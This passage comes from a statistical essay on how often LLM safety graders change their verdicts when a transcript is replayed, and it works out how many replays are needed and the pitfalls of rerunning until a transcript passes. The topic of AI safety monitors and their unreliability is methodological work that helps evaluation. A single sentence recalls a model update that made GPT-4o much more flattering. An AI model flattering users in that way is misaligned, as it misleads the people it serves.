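| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

On the third benchmark, where judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, the agreement between a judge's repeated ratings depended heavily on the criterion. For both DeepSeek and Qwen, agreement was high on coherence and factual consistency but low on fluency.

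Qwen, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench cases. When three runs are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so pairs of Qwen's runs disagreed, on average, on at least about 26% of the cases.

Two very different judges could produce that figure. One has a flip rate of 15% on every item, while the other always gives the same verdict on about half the items and is equally likely to give either verdict on the rest. Both would give the same verdict in all three runs about 61% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier's results show that these judges often change their verdicts, but three runs and an overall alpha can't show whether a few items are responsible.

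Haldar and Hockenmaier also compared the SummaC verdicts with human labels. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Turning off sampling, so that the judge gave the same verdict every time, lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The researchers conclude that making the judge consistent reduces its accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the losses were no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs of the same judge.

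### Numerical scores

Scores can change without crossing a pass mark, so studies of scoring usually report standard deviations instead of flip rates. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) took real questions and answers from a company's chatbot and had five models score them for relevance, accuracy and completeness on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model scored every answer ten times at temperature 0 and ten at temperature 1.

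Completeness scores varied most. Lowering the temperature made scores from the GPT models and Gemini more consistent but hardly changed the consistency of the Claude models, and Haiku's completeness scores varied more at temperature 0. At temperature 1, Gemini gave most answers an accuracy score of 1 on every run, but it gave a few others 1 on some runs and 0 on others. A single score was almost useless for those few answers, even though Gemini's average consistency was high.

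The scoring prompt may have contributed to these jumps because it required a score of 0 on every criterion if the answer said that the assistant could not find the information "or something similar". That rule might or might not apply to an answer that explains what the assistant can't do and then offers some help, much as a rule about partial assistance might or might not apply to the Wi-Fi refusal.

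Lau's evidence is less precise about how much verdicts vary, because most of the results appear only in charts and the data are private. Lau writes that Gemini's variation fell to zero at temperature 0 but also concludes that no model was fully deterministic. Part of the measured variation may come from the parser, because some replies did not follow the required format and their scores were miscalculated or invalid.

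*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a German benchmark of models for public administration, shows how averages can hide changes in individual scores. It uses GPT-4o mini to judge some of the results. To test the judge, the researchers had it score each of 200 sampled items per task ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

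Individual scores varied more than the mean, with an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 depending on the metric. The mean is steadier because independent errors largely cancel out, and averaging 200 of them reduces their spread by a factor of about 14. But Dalerci and colleagues warn that the remaining noise is about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in their ranking, and they advise treating the ranking as a set of broad tiers.

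An average standard deviation of 0.05 could mean that every score moves by about 0.05 between calls, or that nine items in ten never change while the tenth gets 0 on half its calls and 1 on the other half. A team that only wants to rank models can accept either. A team investigating one strange score needs to know if the second is happening, though the first would be harmless.

### Results on newer judges

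Most of these judges are now old. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini from April 2025, and the newest models in Lau's study came out in late 2025. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested a more recent group of 21 judges from nine providers. The group includes GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in February or March 2026. The paper's consistency test repeated each evaluation three to five times at temperature 0, with response caching turned off.

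Two of the less powerful judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, were almost perfectly consistent across repeated trials, with a reliability of at least 0.95. Evidently, a judge need not be a leading model to repeat its verdicts at temperature 0. Both judges also strongly favoured answers in one position, a problem that repetition alone does not reveal. Norman and colleagues also report a "position flip rate", but it measures how often verdicts change when the two answers swap places, so it isn't comparable with Yagubyan's flip rate.

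High agreement at temperature 0 does not reliably predict how consistent a judge will be at a provider's default temperature. Norman and colleagues report that earlier studies found the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. This matters more with newer models because some no longer accept a temperature setting. The judge called Luna changed some of its verdicts in the uncached spot check, which suggests that newer judges still have this problem. None of the studies in this section tested a model released after March 2026.

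### Why the average does not describe one transcript

When researchers report results for each item, a minority of items usually accounts for most of the changes. Half of Yagubyan's tasks produced about nine-tenths of the minority verdicts, and in Lau's study, Gemini's accuracy scores varied on only a few questions. Rane found that changes were similarly concentrated in questions where the model's token choices were close.

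A grader can have an average flip rate of 14% on safety transcripts even if very few of them have a flip rate near 14%. For example, it might pass an ordinary refusal on every call but split almost evenly between pass and fail on the refusal that mentions WEP.

The team also picked the Wi-Fi transcript because of an odd verdict, and unstable items produce more odd verdicts. About nine in ten minority verdicts in Yagubyan's data come from the less stable half of the tasks. So if the Wi-Fi verdict was a minority verdict, the average flip rate is too low an estimate for that transcript. But the team does not yet know whether "unsafe" is the grader's minority verdict on this transcript or its usual one.

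## What three, five or twenty replays can establish

The team can find out by replaying the transcript and counting the "unsafe" verdicts, but some questions take far more replays to answer than others. Three "unsafe" verdicts in three replays practically rule out that the original verdict was a rare accident. To show that the judge returns "unsafe" more than 95% of the time, the team needs 59 "unsafe" verdicts in a row.

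### The binomial model

Suppose that every replay returns "unsafe" with the same probability *p*, and that no replay affects another. (Replays on a shared endpoint can break both assumptions, and they may then carry less information than the formulas below imply.) The probability of exactly *k* "unsafe" verdicts in *n* replays is:

P(*k* of *n*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* replays return "unsafe". If *p* is 0.4, five replays return exactly two "unsafe" verdicts with probability 10 × 0.4² × 0.6³, or about 35%. All *n* replays return "unsafe" with probability *p*ⁿ, and none of them does with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

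### Exact bounds and the rule of three

If every replay returns "unsafe", the estimate *k*/*n* is 100% whether the team made three replays or three hundred. A confidence bound brings out the difference. The team rejects every value of *p* that would produce a unanimous result less than 5% of the time, and the smallest value left is the solution of *p*ⁿ = 0.05:

*p* ≥ 0.05^(1/*n*)

If no replay returns "unsafe", the same reasoning starts from (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and gives an upper bound:

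*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the second formula for small drug trials in which no patient has the side effect being studied. In its example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing, and researchers want to know if an additional treatment prevents this. If seven patients receive both treatments and none loses hearing, that is enough to conclude, at 90% confidence, that the rate with the additional treatment is below 31%.

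| Replays | If all return "unsafe", *p* is at least | If none does, *p* is at most | Rule of three for the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column uses the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on *p* at about 3/*n*. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a drug is free of the side effect. With three replays, the rule gives an upper bound of 1, which excludes no value of *p*. By symmetry, if all *n* replays return "unsafe", *p* is at least about 1 − 3/*n*.

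It takes at least 59 unanimous replays to put *p* above 0.95 or below 0.05. A judge that meets this standard will often fail the test. If *p* is 0.98, the chance of 59 "unsafe" verdicts in a row is only 30%. A plan that allows one exception needs 93 replays. Few teams will want to run that many replays of one transcript, and most decisions don't require it.

Mixed results leave a lot of uncertainty about how often the judge returns each verdict. If eight of twenty replays return "unsafe", the estimated rate is 40%, with an exact 95% interval from 19% to 64%. At the same proportion, the interval is 12% to 74% for ten replays and 26% to 55% for fifty. So twenty replays can show that the Wi-Fi transcript is borderline without showing which verdict the judge returns more often.

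### Accidents are easier to exclude than coin flips

The chance that three replays all return "unsafe" is one in a million for a judge that returns it once in a hundred calls, and one in eight for a judge that returns it half the time.

| True value of *p* | 3 of 3 "unsafe" | 5 of 5 "unsafe" | 20 of 20 "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | Practically never |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 0.03% | Practically never |
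| 0.5 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 1 in a million |
| 0.8 | 51% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 36% |

Three recurrences are therefore strong evidence that the verdict wasn't a rare accident, but they are weak evidence against a divided judge because they favour *p* = 1 over *p* = 0.5 by eight to one. Five recurrences raise that ratio to 32 to one, but they hardly distinguish *p* = 1 from *p* = 0.95, and even twenty don't distinguish those two values well.

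The same problem affects replays that all return "safe". If the judge returns "unsafe" on 20% of its calls, three replays will miss it about half the time, five will miss it 33% of the time, and twenty about 1% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one "unsafe" verdict takes 14 replays if the judge returns "unsafe" on 20% of calls, 29 if it does so on 10%, and 299 if it does so on 1%.

Researchers sometimes read too much into three matching results. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate business software, several models attempted an expense-reimbursement task three times. One of them, Doubao, scored 0.10 each time, which the paper describes as "suggesting a deterministic failure mode". But three matching runs are compatible with a 37% chance of that score on any one run. Another model, Gemini, scored 0.10 on its first two runs and 0.70 on the third. If the test had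 stopped after two runs, Gemini would have looked as deterministic as Doubao. These were new runs of the agents rather than replays of a judge, but the same arithmetic applies.

### How selection changes the odds

The chance that this particular transcript lies above a 95% bound depends partly on how common repeatable anomalies are among the transcripts the team replays, so it need not be 95%.

Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 polite refusals. The judge always returns "unsafe" for 5 of them, returns it half the time for 20, and returns it once in a hundred calls for the other 975. The judge grades each refusal once, and the team then replays every one the judge marked "unsafe". The table gives the average number left at each stage.

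| Kind of transcript | All items | Marked "unsafe" at first | After 3 of 3 recurrences | After 5 of 5 recurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| *p* = 0.01 | 975 | 9.75 | 0.00001 | Practically 0 |
| Share with *p* = 1 | 0.5% | 20% | 80% | 94% |

The judge marks about 25 refusals "unsafe", and only a fifth of them are repeatable anomalies. Three replays remove all the rare accidents but leave about one item on which the judge is evenly divided, or one in five of those remaining. After five replays, that share falls to about one in seventeen.

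After three replays, about eleven refusals have come back "safe" every time, and on average 1.25 of them are evenly divided items. A team that dismisses all eleven will usually make at least one mistake, by dismissing a transcript that the judge would fail on half of its calls.

The team uses the original verdict only to choose which 25 refusals to replay. Counting it as a replay too would turn three recurrences out of three into four out of four and raise the lower bound on *p* from 0.37 to 0.47 without any new evidence.

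The 80% and 94% figures depend on the assumed mix of transcripts. In the next table, the divided items change, the five repeatable anomalies stay the same, and the remaining items all have *p* = 0.01.

| Divided items among the 1,000 | Repeatable share after 3 of 3 | After 5 of 5 | After 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with *p* = 0.5 | 80% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 100 with *p* = 0.5 | 44% | 76% | 99% |
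| 20 with *p* = 0.8 | 38% | 49% | 74% |

If the evaluation contains no repeatable anomalies, every item that passes the replay test is a divided item, however many times its verdict recurs. With 20 evenly divided items, about one would pass a three-replay test.

No team knows its mix exactly. Replaying a random sample of its transcripts, including those with ordinary verdicts, gives a rough estimate, but a sample of 100 would contain only about two of the 20 divided items. It is more honest to calculate the result under two or three plausible mixes. If the result changes a lot, as it does between the first and second rows after three replays, the team needs more replays. After ten, those two rows agree, but the third still differs. A judge with *p* = 0.8 is hard to tell from one with *p* = 1, and for some decisions the difference may not matter.

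### Why rerunning until it passes fails

A team under pressure to release a model may be tempted to replay an "unsafe" verdict until the judge returns "safe", and then accept that result. If the judge returns "unsafe" on half its calls, at least one of three replays will return "safe" 87.5% of the time. Even if it returns "unsafe" on 80% of its calls, the chance of getting at least one "safe" is 49% with three replays and 89% with ten. The transcript is certain to stay failed only if the judge returns "unsafe" on every call.

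The same arithmetic applies to MagicSchool's remedy for false alarms, which fails an output only if every run of the judge fails it. This rule is reasonable if most flags are accidents and a missed failure does little harm. But in a safety evaluation, it passes most of the transcripts on which the judge's verdict varies between runs, and a careful person should probably read those first.

In drug manufacturing, the abuse of retesting is called "testing into compliance," which the trade magazine BioPharm International describes as testing a lot repeatedly until one sample meets the specification, then accepting the lot on that single result. A sample laboratory procedure, GMPSOP's *Guidance 106 Explanation of Repeat Testing and Retesting*, requires staff to set in advance the number of retests and the point at which they stop testing and evaluate the product.

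According to the FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a laboratory should not blame a failing result on analytical error unless an investigation clearly establishes the cause. Staff should keep the original test solutions, and they can rerun the same solution if they suspect a brief instrument malfunction. Replaying a stored transcript closely resembles rerunning the solution. But the FDA expects laboratory errors to be rare and traceable, whereas a judge at temperature 1 can return a stray "unsafe" when nothing is broken. An AI team can therefore call a verdict a sampling artifact without finding a fault, as long as it has made enough replays and reports them all.

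Stopping once the desired result appears can also make an unstable verdict look repeatable. Suppose a team replays a case until it gets five "unsafe" verdicts in a row. If the judge returns "unsafe" half the time, the team has a 3.1% chance of getting that run with only five calls, but a 25% chance if it allows up to twenty. A report that mentions only the successful run would look the same in both cases.

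### A two-stage rule

Giving every flagged transcript twenty replays would waste calls on easy cases, and giving each one only three would leave too many coin flips among the survivors. Yagubyan's suggestion for benchmarks is to screen with 5 to 10 trials and then run 20 to 50 on the ambiguous items. A team investigating single verdicts could adapt this as follows, and write the rule down before the first replay:

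1. Replay each flagged transcript five times.
2. If all five return "unsafe", treat the verdict as a repeatable anomaly for now. If all five return "safe", treat it as a sampling artifact for now.
3. After any other result, including a reply with no verdict, make twenty new replays.
4. Estimate *p* from the twenty new replays alone, and report both sets of counts.

The estimate excludes the first five replays for the same reason it excludes the original verdict. Transcripts reach the second stage only if their first five results were mixed, so including those results would bias the estimate towards 0.5. If the true *p* is 0.95, transcripts that reach the second stage were judged "unsafe" in an average of 78% of their first five replays.

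| True value of *p* | Called repeatable after 5 | Called an artifact after 5 | Sent to the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 77% | Practically 0% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 3% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.01 | Practically 0% | 95% | 5% |

For the 25 or so flagged refusals in the example, the rule takes about 320 calls on average, compared with about 500 if each refusal is replayed twenty times. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the repeatable anomalies and the rare accidents.

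The rule is weakest for a transcript with *p* = 0.2, which it dismisses a third of the time. If a transcript's content is dangerous enough that a one-in-five "unsafe" rate would matter, the team should set a larger first stage, such as 14 replays, which would catch such a transcript 95% of the time. A team could also require twenty replays of any verdict that would block a release by itself. Either exception works if the team decides on it before seeing the counts.

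### Checking a repair

Replays can also test whether a change to the judge worked, but three replays before the change and three after give only weak evidence, even if every verdict changes. For example, the judge might return "unsafe" for the Wi-Fi transcript in all three replays, then "safe" in all three after the team rewrites the rubric to allow general security advice.

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce such a pattern. If the new rubric made no difference, the three "unsafe" verdicts were equally likely to fall on any three of the six calls. There are 20 ways to choose three calls from six. One puts all the "unsafe" verdicts before the change and another puts them all after it, so a split this extreme in either direction has a probability of 2 in 20, or 0.10. Statisticians call this probability a P-value, which is unrelated to the recurrence rate *p*.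 By convention, they usually want it below 0.05.

| "Unsafe" before the change | "Unsafe" after the change | Two-sided P-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.048 |
| 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.03 |

Five replays without the repair and five with it are a sensible minimum, but they are enough only to detect a large change in the recurrence rate. Detecting a drop from 1 to 0.5 takes about ten of each, and even then the result will often be inconclusive.

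A low P-value shows that the rate changed, but not that the problem is gone. If five replays produce no "unsafe" verdicts, *p* could still be as high as 0.45. To claim that the new rubric brings the rate below 5%, the team needs 59 replays with that rubric, all without an "unsafe" verdict. The number of replays with the old rubric does not affect that claim.

Selection can also make a useless repair look successful. In the example with 1,000 refusals, the survivors of three replays include 1.25 evenly divided items on average. If the team changes only a comma in the rubric and replays such an item three more times, at least one replay will return "safe" 87.5% of the time, and all three will do so 12.5% of the time. The earlier count was high because the team kept only transcripts with high counts. To avoid this error, the team should compare new replays under the old rubric with new replays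 under the revised one.

### Published advice on repeat counts

Recommendations range from three repeats to fifty, largely because they serve different purposes. Braintrust's course suggests 3 to 5 trials as a starting point for most uses and averages the scores, which reduces the noise in an overall score that already averages many items. For a single transcript, even if all five trials agree, a two-sided test at the usual 5% level can't rule out an even split between two verdicts, because a fair coin gives five matching results 6% of the time.

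Yagubyan recommends at least 10 trials for a reproducible result, 20 for publication and 50 for leaderboards or decisions about releasing a model. These numbers come partly from the study's reliability curve, so they are meant for recovering the judge's majority verdict, not for measuring *p* precisely. The first two recommendations specify temperature 0, but Yagubyan measured the curve at temperature 1, which weakens the advice. Elsewhere the paper suggests that 3 to 5 repeats are useful at temperature 0, but it doesn't explain how this fits with the minimum of 10.

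Under the two-sided test, one of two verdicts must appear at least 9 times in 10 trials, 15 times in 20, or 33 times in 50 to show that it is the judge's usual verdict. The figure for 50 trials is Yagubyan's. Fifty trials can therefore detect a majority of about two to one, but they will usually miss a preference of 55% to 45%.

Studies of whole benchmarks need fewer repeats because each repeat covers many items. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, had its judge grade the same stored agent runs three times. The overall success rates of the two models it tested varied by less than two percentage points, and their order did not change. Three passes were a reasonable check on the ranking, but they provide little evidence about whether any one verdict is reproducible.

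If the evaluated system is also rerun, its own variation adds to the judge's. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they chose. They recommend a power analysis instead of a fixed number of runs. This analysis calculates how many runs are needed from the estimated noise and the smallest difference researchers need to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites one such analysis of coding agents, in which detecting a gain of two percentage points took about 9 runs and detecting a gain of one point took about 36. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

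The right number of replays also depends on the benchmark. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) repeated tests at three levels of difficulty and found that the stability of the results depended on both task difficulty and model capability. For a strange verdict, the team can do a simpler version of a power analysis by choosing the values of *p* that would lead to different actions, then using the tables above to find how many replays would tell them apart.

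### What programmers learned from flaky tests

Software developers have the same problem with flaky tests, automated tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. They usually look for them by rerunning tests. The failing tests that developers see are a selected group, like the team's 25 flagged refusals. Google reported that about 63,000 of its 4.2 million tests, or 1.5%, had a flaky run in a typical week, yet 84% of its changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test, according to figures collected in *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022). Reliable tests seldom fail unless someone breaks the code, so a small minority of unreliable ones can produce most of the new failures.

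Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, measured how many reruns developers need. They ran 876,186 tests from 22,352 projects 400 times each, half of the runs in a fixed order and half in random orders, and found 7,571 flaky tests. Some failed only when other tests ran before them in a certain order, and others failed because of the machines. For the remaining 952, the answer depended heavily on whether a developer started from a failure or from a pass:

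- After a failure, one rerun was enough for most of these flaky tests to have a 95% chance of passing and so revealing themselves.
- To be 95% sure that a passing test was not flaky, a developer would need about 170 runs.

Both figures follow from low failure rates. By the rule of three, 170 runs correspond to a failure rate of a little under 2%, and a test that fails this rarely will almost certainly pass on its next run. Ten reruns should reveal no more than a third of these flaky tests.

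The advice to rerun once needs checking before it is applied to AI judges. It works for rare accidents, but many of a judge's odd verdicts may instead come from items that it judges differently from run to run. In the example, a single replay would return "safe" for about five of the ten evenly divided refusals. If the team closed those cases as accidents, it would dismiss transcripts that the judge fails half the time.

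Gruber and colleagues also object to the common practice of accepting a test if it passes once in several reruns. The failures may come from a real bug in the software rather than a fault in the test, and accepting the pass hides that bug. Rerunning also takes a lot of resources, and they cite a report that Google used 2% to 16% of its resources on it. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023) notes that some test frameworks offer automatic reruns but discourage their use. In replies to readers, Google (2016) admitted that it kept no accurate count of how often flaky tests were masking real bugs. An AI team that dismisses strange verdicts should keep such a count, for example by having a person read a sample of the dismissed transcripts.

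A few studies ran the same tests thousands of times. For *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025) ran a quantum-computing library's tests 10,000 times on each of 23 releases, which took about 70 years of processor time. Of 27,026 different tests, 62 were flaky, with a median failure rate of 9 in 10,000. A test that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 4.9% chance of failing at least once in 50 reruns and a 63% chance in 1,000. Kim and colleagues also cite the earlier FlakeFlagger dataset of 10,000 runs per project, in which 10 reruns found 26% of the flaky tests, 100 found 45% and 1,000 found 67%.

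Even 10,000 runs left the lowest failure rates uncertain. If a test failed once in 10,000 runs, its true failure rate could plausibly be about five times lower. At that rate, a developer would need about 169,000 more runs for a 95% chance of seeing another failure. Kim and colleagues recommend a few reruns for each code change, more every night, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness. The two-stage rule for AI judges also limits the number of replays, but it assigns the extra ones according to the first results.

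Three of the 62 flaky tests failed at least 99% of the time. If a developer reran one of them five times, there would be at least a 95% chance that all five runs failed, and the developer would reasonably conclude that the test always failed. A judge with *p* = 0.99 would look just as consistent in five replays, and for most decisions the team could treat it as fully consistent.

The lowest rates matter less when the team is investigating one transcript. If the judge returns "unsafe" for the Wi-Fi refusal once in 1,000 calls, the team can call that verdict a sampling artifact without knowing the exact rate. But an evaluation with 100,000 such refusals would produce about 100 "unsafe" marks, so when a team finds many strange verdicts, they may share an explanation. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) found that 75% of 810 flaky tests belonged to clusters that tended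 to fail together, with an average of 13.5 tests per cluster. They attribute these failures to shared causes, which developers can fix once for the whole cluster.

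## When replays share the same hidden conditions

The formulas for three, five and twenty replays assume that no replay affects another and that *p* stays the same throughout. But verdicts from different replays can share a cause, as flaky tests that fail together do. Five calls made within a minute may reach the same server, under the same load, running the same build of the model. Even if each call starts a fresh judge instance and bypasses the response cache, all five may be more likely to return "unsafe" for a reason that disappears by the evening.

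### What a burst of replays is worth

Suppose a provider is halfway through replacing one build of the judge with another. The old build returns "unsafe" for the Wi-Fi transcript 85% of the time and the new one 15%, and each handles half of all calls, so *p* is 0.5. All five replays return "unsafe" 3% of the time if each goes to a build at random, and 22% of the time if the whole burst goes to the same build.

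The correlation between two replays in the same burst, *r*, measures this dependence. It compares how much the rate of "unsafe" varies between hidden conditions with the total variance of a single verdict:

*r* = Var(rate under each condition) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Each build's rate is 0.35 away from the average, so *r* is 0.35² / 0.25, or about 0.5. The variance of the observed share *k*/*n* then has one term for each replay and one for each pair of replays, which together give:

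Var(*k*/*n*) = *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Independent replays would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent replays that would estimate *p* equally well:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Replays in one burst | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
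| 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

The effective size never exceeds 1/*r*, however long the burst is. At *r* = 0.5, a hundred replays in one burst provide less information than two independent replays. Five "unsafe" verdicts out of five would put *p* above 0.55 if the replays were independent, but at *r* = 0.5 their effective size is only 1.7, and the lower bound falls to roughly 0.17.

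The size of *r* depends on the judge. Rounding differences might move a one-word judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts between 60% and 57% at temperature 1. If each rate applies half the time, *r* is only about 0.001, because every call still makes its own random choice, and a burst of twenty replays is nearly as informative as twenty independent ones. At temperature 0, the verdict in a near tie can depend on the server load, so if the load stays the same for the whole burst, every replay agrees and *r* is 1. Bursts are most misleading for near ties at temperature 0, and at any temperature if the provider runs different versions of the judge.

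The team cannot estimate *r* from one burst, because *r* depends on differences between bursts. Five "unsafe" verdicts could come from a judge that always returns "unsafe" or from a divided judge whose five calls all ran under the same condition. Even a mixed result shows only the rate at that moment. With pairs of replays in several separate bursts, the team can estimate *r* as 1 − *d* / [2*p*(1 − *p*)], where *d* is the observed share of pairs that disagree and 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the share expected from independent calls. But the estimate is rough. If *p* is 0.5, ten pairs should contain an average of five disagreements when *r* is 0 and 2.5 when *r* is 0.5, and chance can easily hide that difference.

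Published correlations between a judge's votes are usually measured across many items rather than across replays of a single item. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had judges vote repeatedly on 419 comparisons in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. The correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Votes correlate across items when the same items are hard for a judge every time, even if its replays of any single item are independent. This correlation explains why using five votes instead of one raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, but it does not give a value of *r* for the Wi-Fi transcript.

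### Zhu and Zhang's two failed campaigns

The most detailed evidence on replays over time comes from Zhu and Zhang, who originally wanted to know whether a judge that sees part of a worked arithmetic solution can predict if the final answer will be correct. They preregistered the standards that the judge had to meet first, fixing them before collecting the data. The judge failed to meet them in both campaigns, so they never reached their original question.

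In the first campaign, the judge gave each of four solutions a probability of being correct, and the researchers ranked the solutions by probability. When they repeated the measurement in the same session, the median change in probability was 0.007, well under the limit of 0.03. But the rankings changed too much to meet their requirement. Their median Spearman correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation, was 0.40, below the required 0.90.

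The two results are consistent because most of the solutions were almost tied. In a typical group, the two closest probabilities differed by about three ten-billionths, so even a tiny change could reverse their order. Zhu and Zhang's own task produced these ties, because in about 84% of the tasks the four solutions were all correct or all wrong, which left nothing to rank. More sampling would not have helped much. Zhu and Zhang simulated a design with 748,000 calls, and it met the standard in none of 500 attempts.

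In the second campaign's next-day replays of the ten-candidate judge, 78 of 100 byte-identical requests returned the same ranking. Zhu and Zhang had required 99. All 100 replays produced valid rankings, and the model name, finish reason and HTTP status never changed, so checking the logs alone would not have revealed a problem.

Zhu and Zhang first called this "overnight drift", but their follow-ups led them to withdraw the name. The table gives the median share of rankings that matched exactly between two rounds of the same 100 requests.

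| Follow-up | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| Ten rounds over two days | 80.5% within a day, 80.0% between days |
| Twenty-five rounds over five other days | 81.5% within a day, 81.0% between days |
| Four providers, within a day | Mistral 74.0%, Qwen 77.5%, OpenAI 85.0%, DeepSeek 87.9% |
| The researchers' own server, with batch-invariant kernels | 98.7% when quiet, about 89% under load |

Waiting overnight between the original calls and the replays made no measurable difference. Rounds a few hours apart disagreed as often as rounds on different days, and changing provider did not solve the problem. One of the five later days was less stable than the rest, with 78.0% agreement, although the researchers' check had passed before that day's calls.

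In the last row, the hidden condition is server load. Eight streams of background requests raised disagreement from 1.3% to 10.8% of rankings, although batch-invariant kernels should have made the load irrelevant. A team that replays a verdict only at quiet hours could therefore overestimate how reproducible it is at busy ones. The test covered one model on one type of machine, and Zhu and Zhang do not claim that load explains the disagreement on shared endpoints.

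The results suggest that replays two hours apart are about as informative as replays a day apart. The experiments do not measure *r* within a burst, because each round contained every request once and the rounds were at least two hours apart.

### From rankings to pass/fail verdicts

A ranking of ten candidates is harder to reproduce exactly than a one-word verdict because it contains 45 pairwise orders, and one changed token can prevent an exact match. In the same 100 replays, the top candidate stayed the same 95 times, and 98.6% of the pairwise orders were unchanged. A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is a single decision, so its stability should be closer to those figures than to the 78% exact-match rate.

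Another of Zhu and Zhang's experiments comes closer to a pass/fail test. They gave the judge one correct solution and nine with planted errors, and checked whether it ranked the correct one above each of the others. Four passes disagreed on 19 of 765 comparisons, or 2.5%. The passes were only minutes apart, though, so shared conditions may have made them agree more often than they would have over several days.

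Other differences could make a safety grader less steady. Zhu and Zhang's judge ran at temperature 0 without extended reasoning, while many graders run at temperature 1 and write a justification first. The Wi-Fi transcript may also be a near tie, because its verdict depends on one disputed sentence. We therefore can't use Zhu and Zhang's percentages to infer that its verdict is either stable or unstable.

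### Does the time of day matter?

For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one physics problem to a dated version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months, at temperature 1. They attribute about 20% of the variance in the ten-reply averages to daily and weekly rhythms, and suggest that providers may switch to cheaper processing when demand is high.

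The evidence for these rhythms is weak. The analysis tested about 88 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, so chance alone would produce about four peaks, and the analysis found six. The averages also varied about as much as they would if the replies were independent. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, which implies 0.082 for averages of ten independent scores. The published figures imply that the actual value was about 0.083, which suggests that any effect of time was small. However, one of the six peaks, at 21 hours, matches the researchers' prediction for a daily rhythm that changes over the week.

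*Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend. Replies came faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but the average results stayed fairly stable. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spacing calls evenly over a full week. This is sensible when the team can wait, because it requires no extra calls and protects against daily or weekly patterns that these studies may have missed.

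### Model changes behind a fixed name

A judge can also change permanently. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a hosted model's name refers to a whole service, including the weights, hidden system prompts, safety filters, sampling settings, software and hardware. The provider can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more flattering, then reversed it within four days, keeping the model's name the same throughout.

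Zhu and Zhang propose that evaluators report how precisely they can identify the judge, on a scale of three levels.

| Level | What identifies the judge | What the replays describe |
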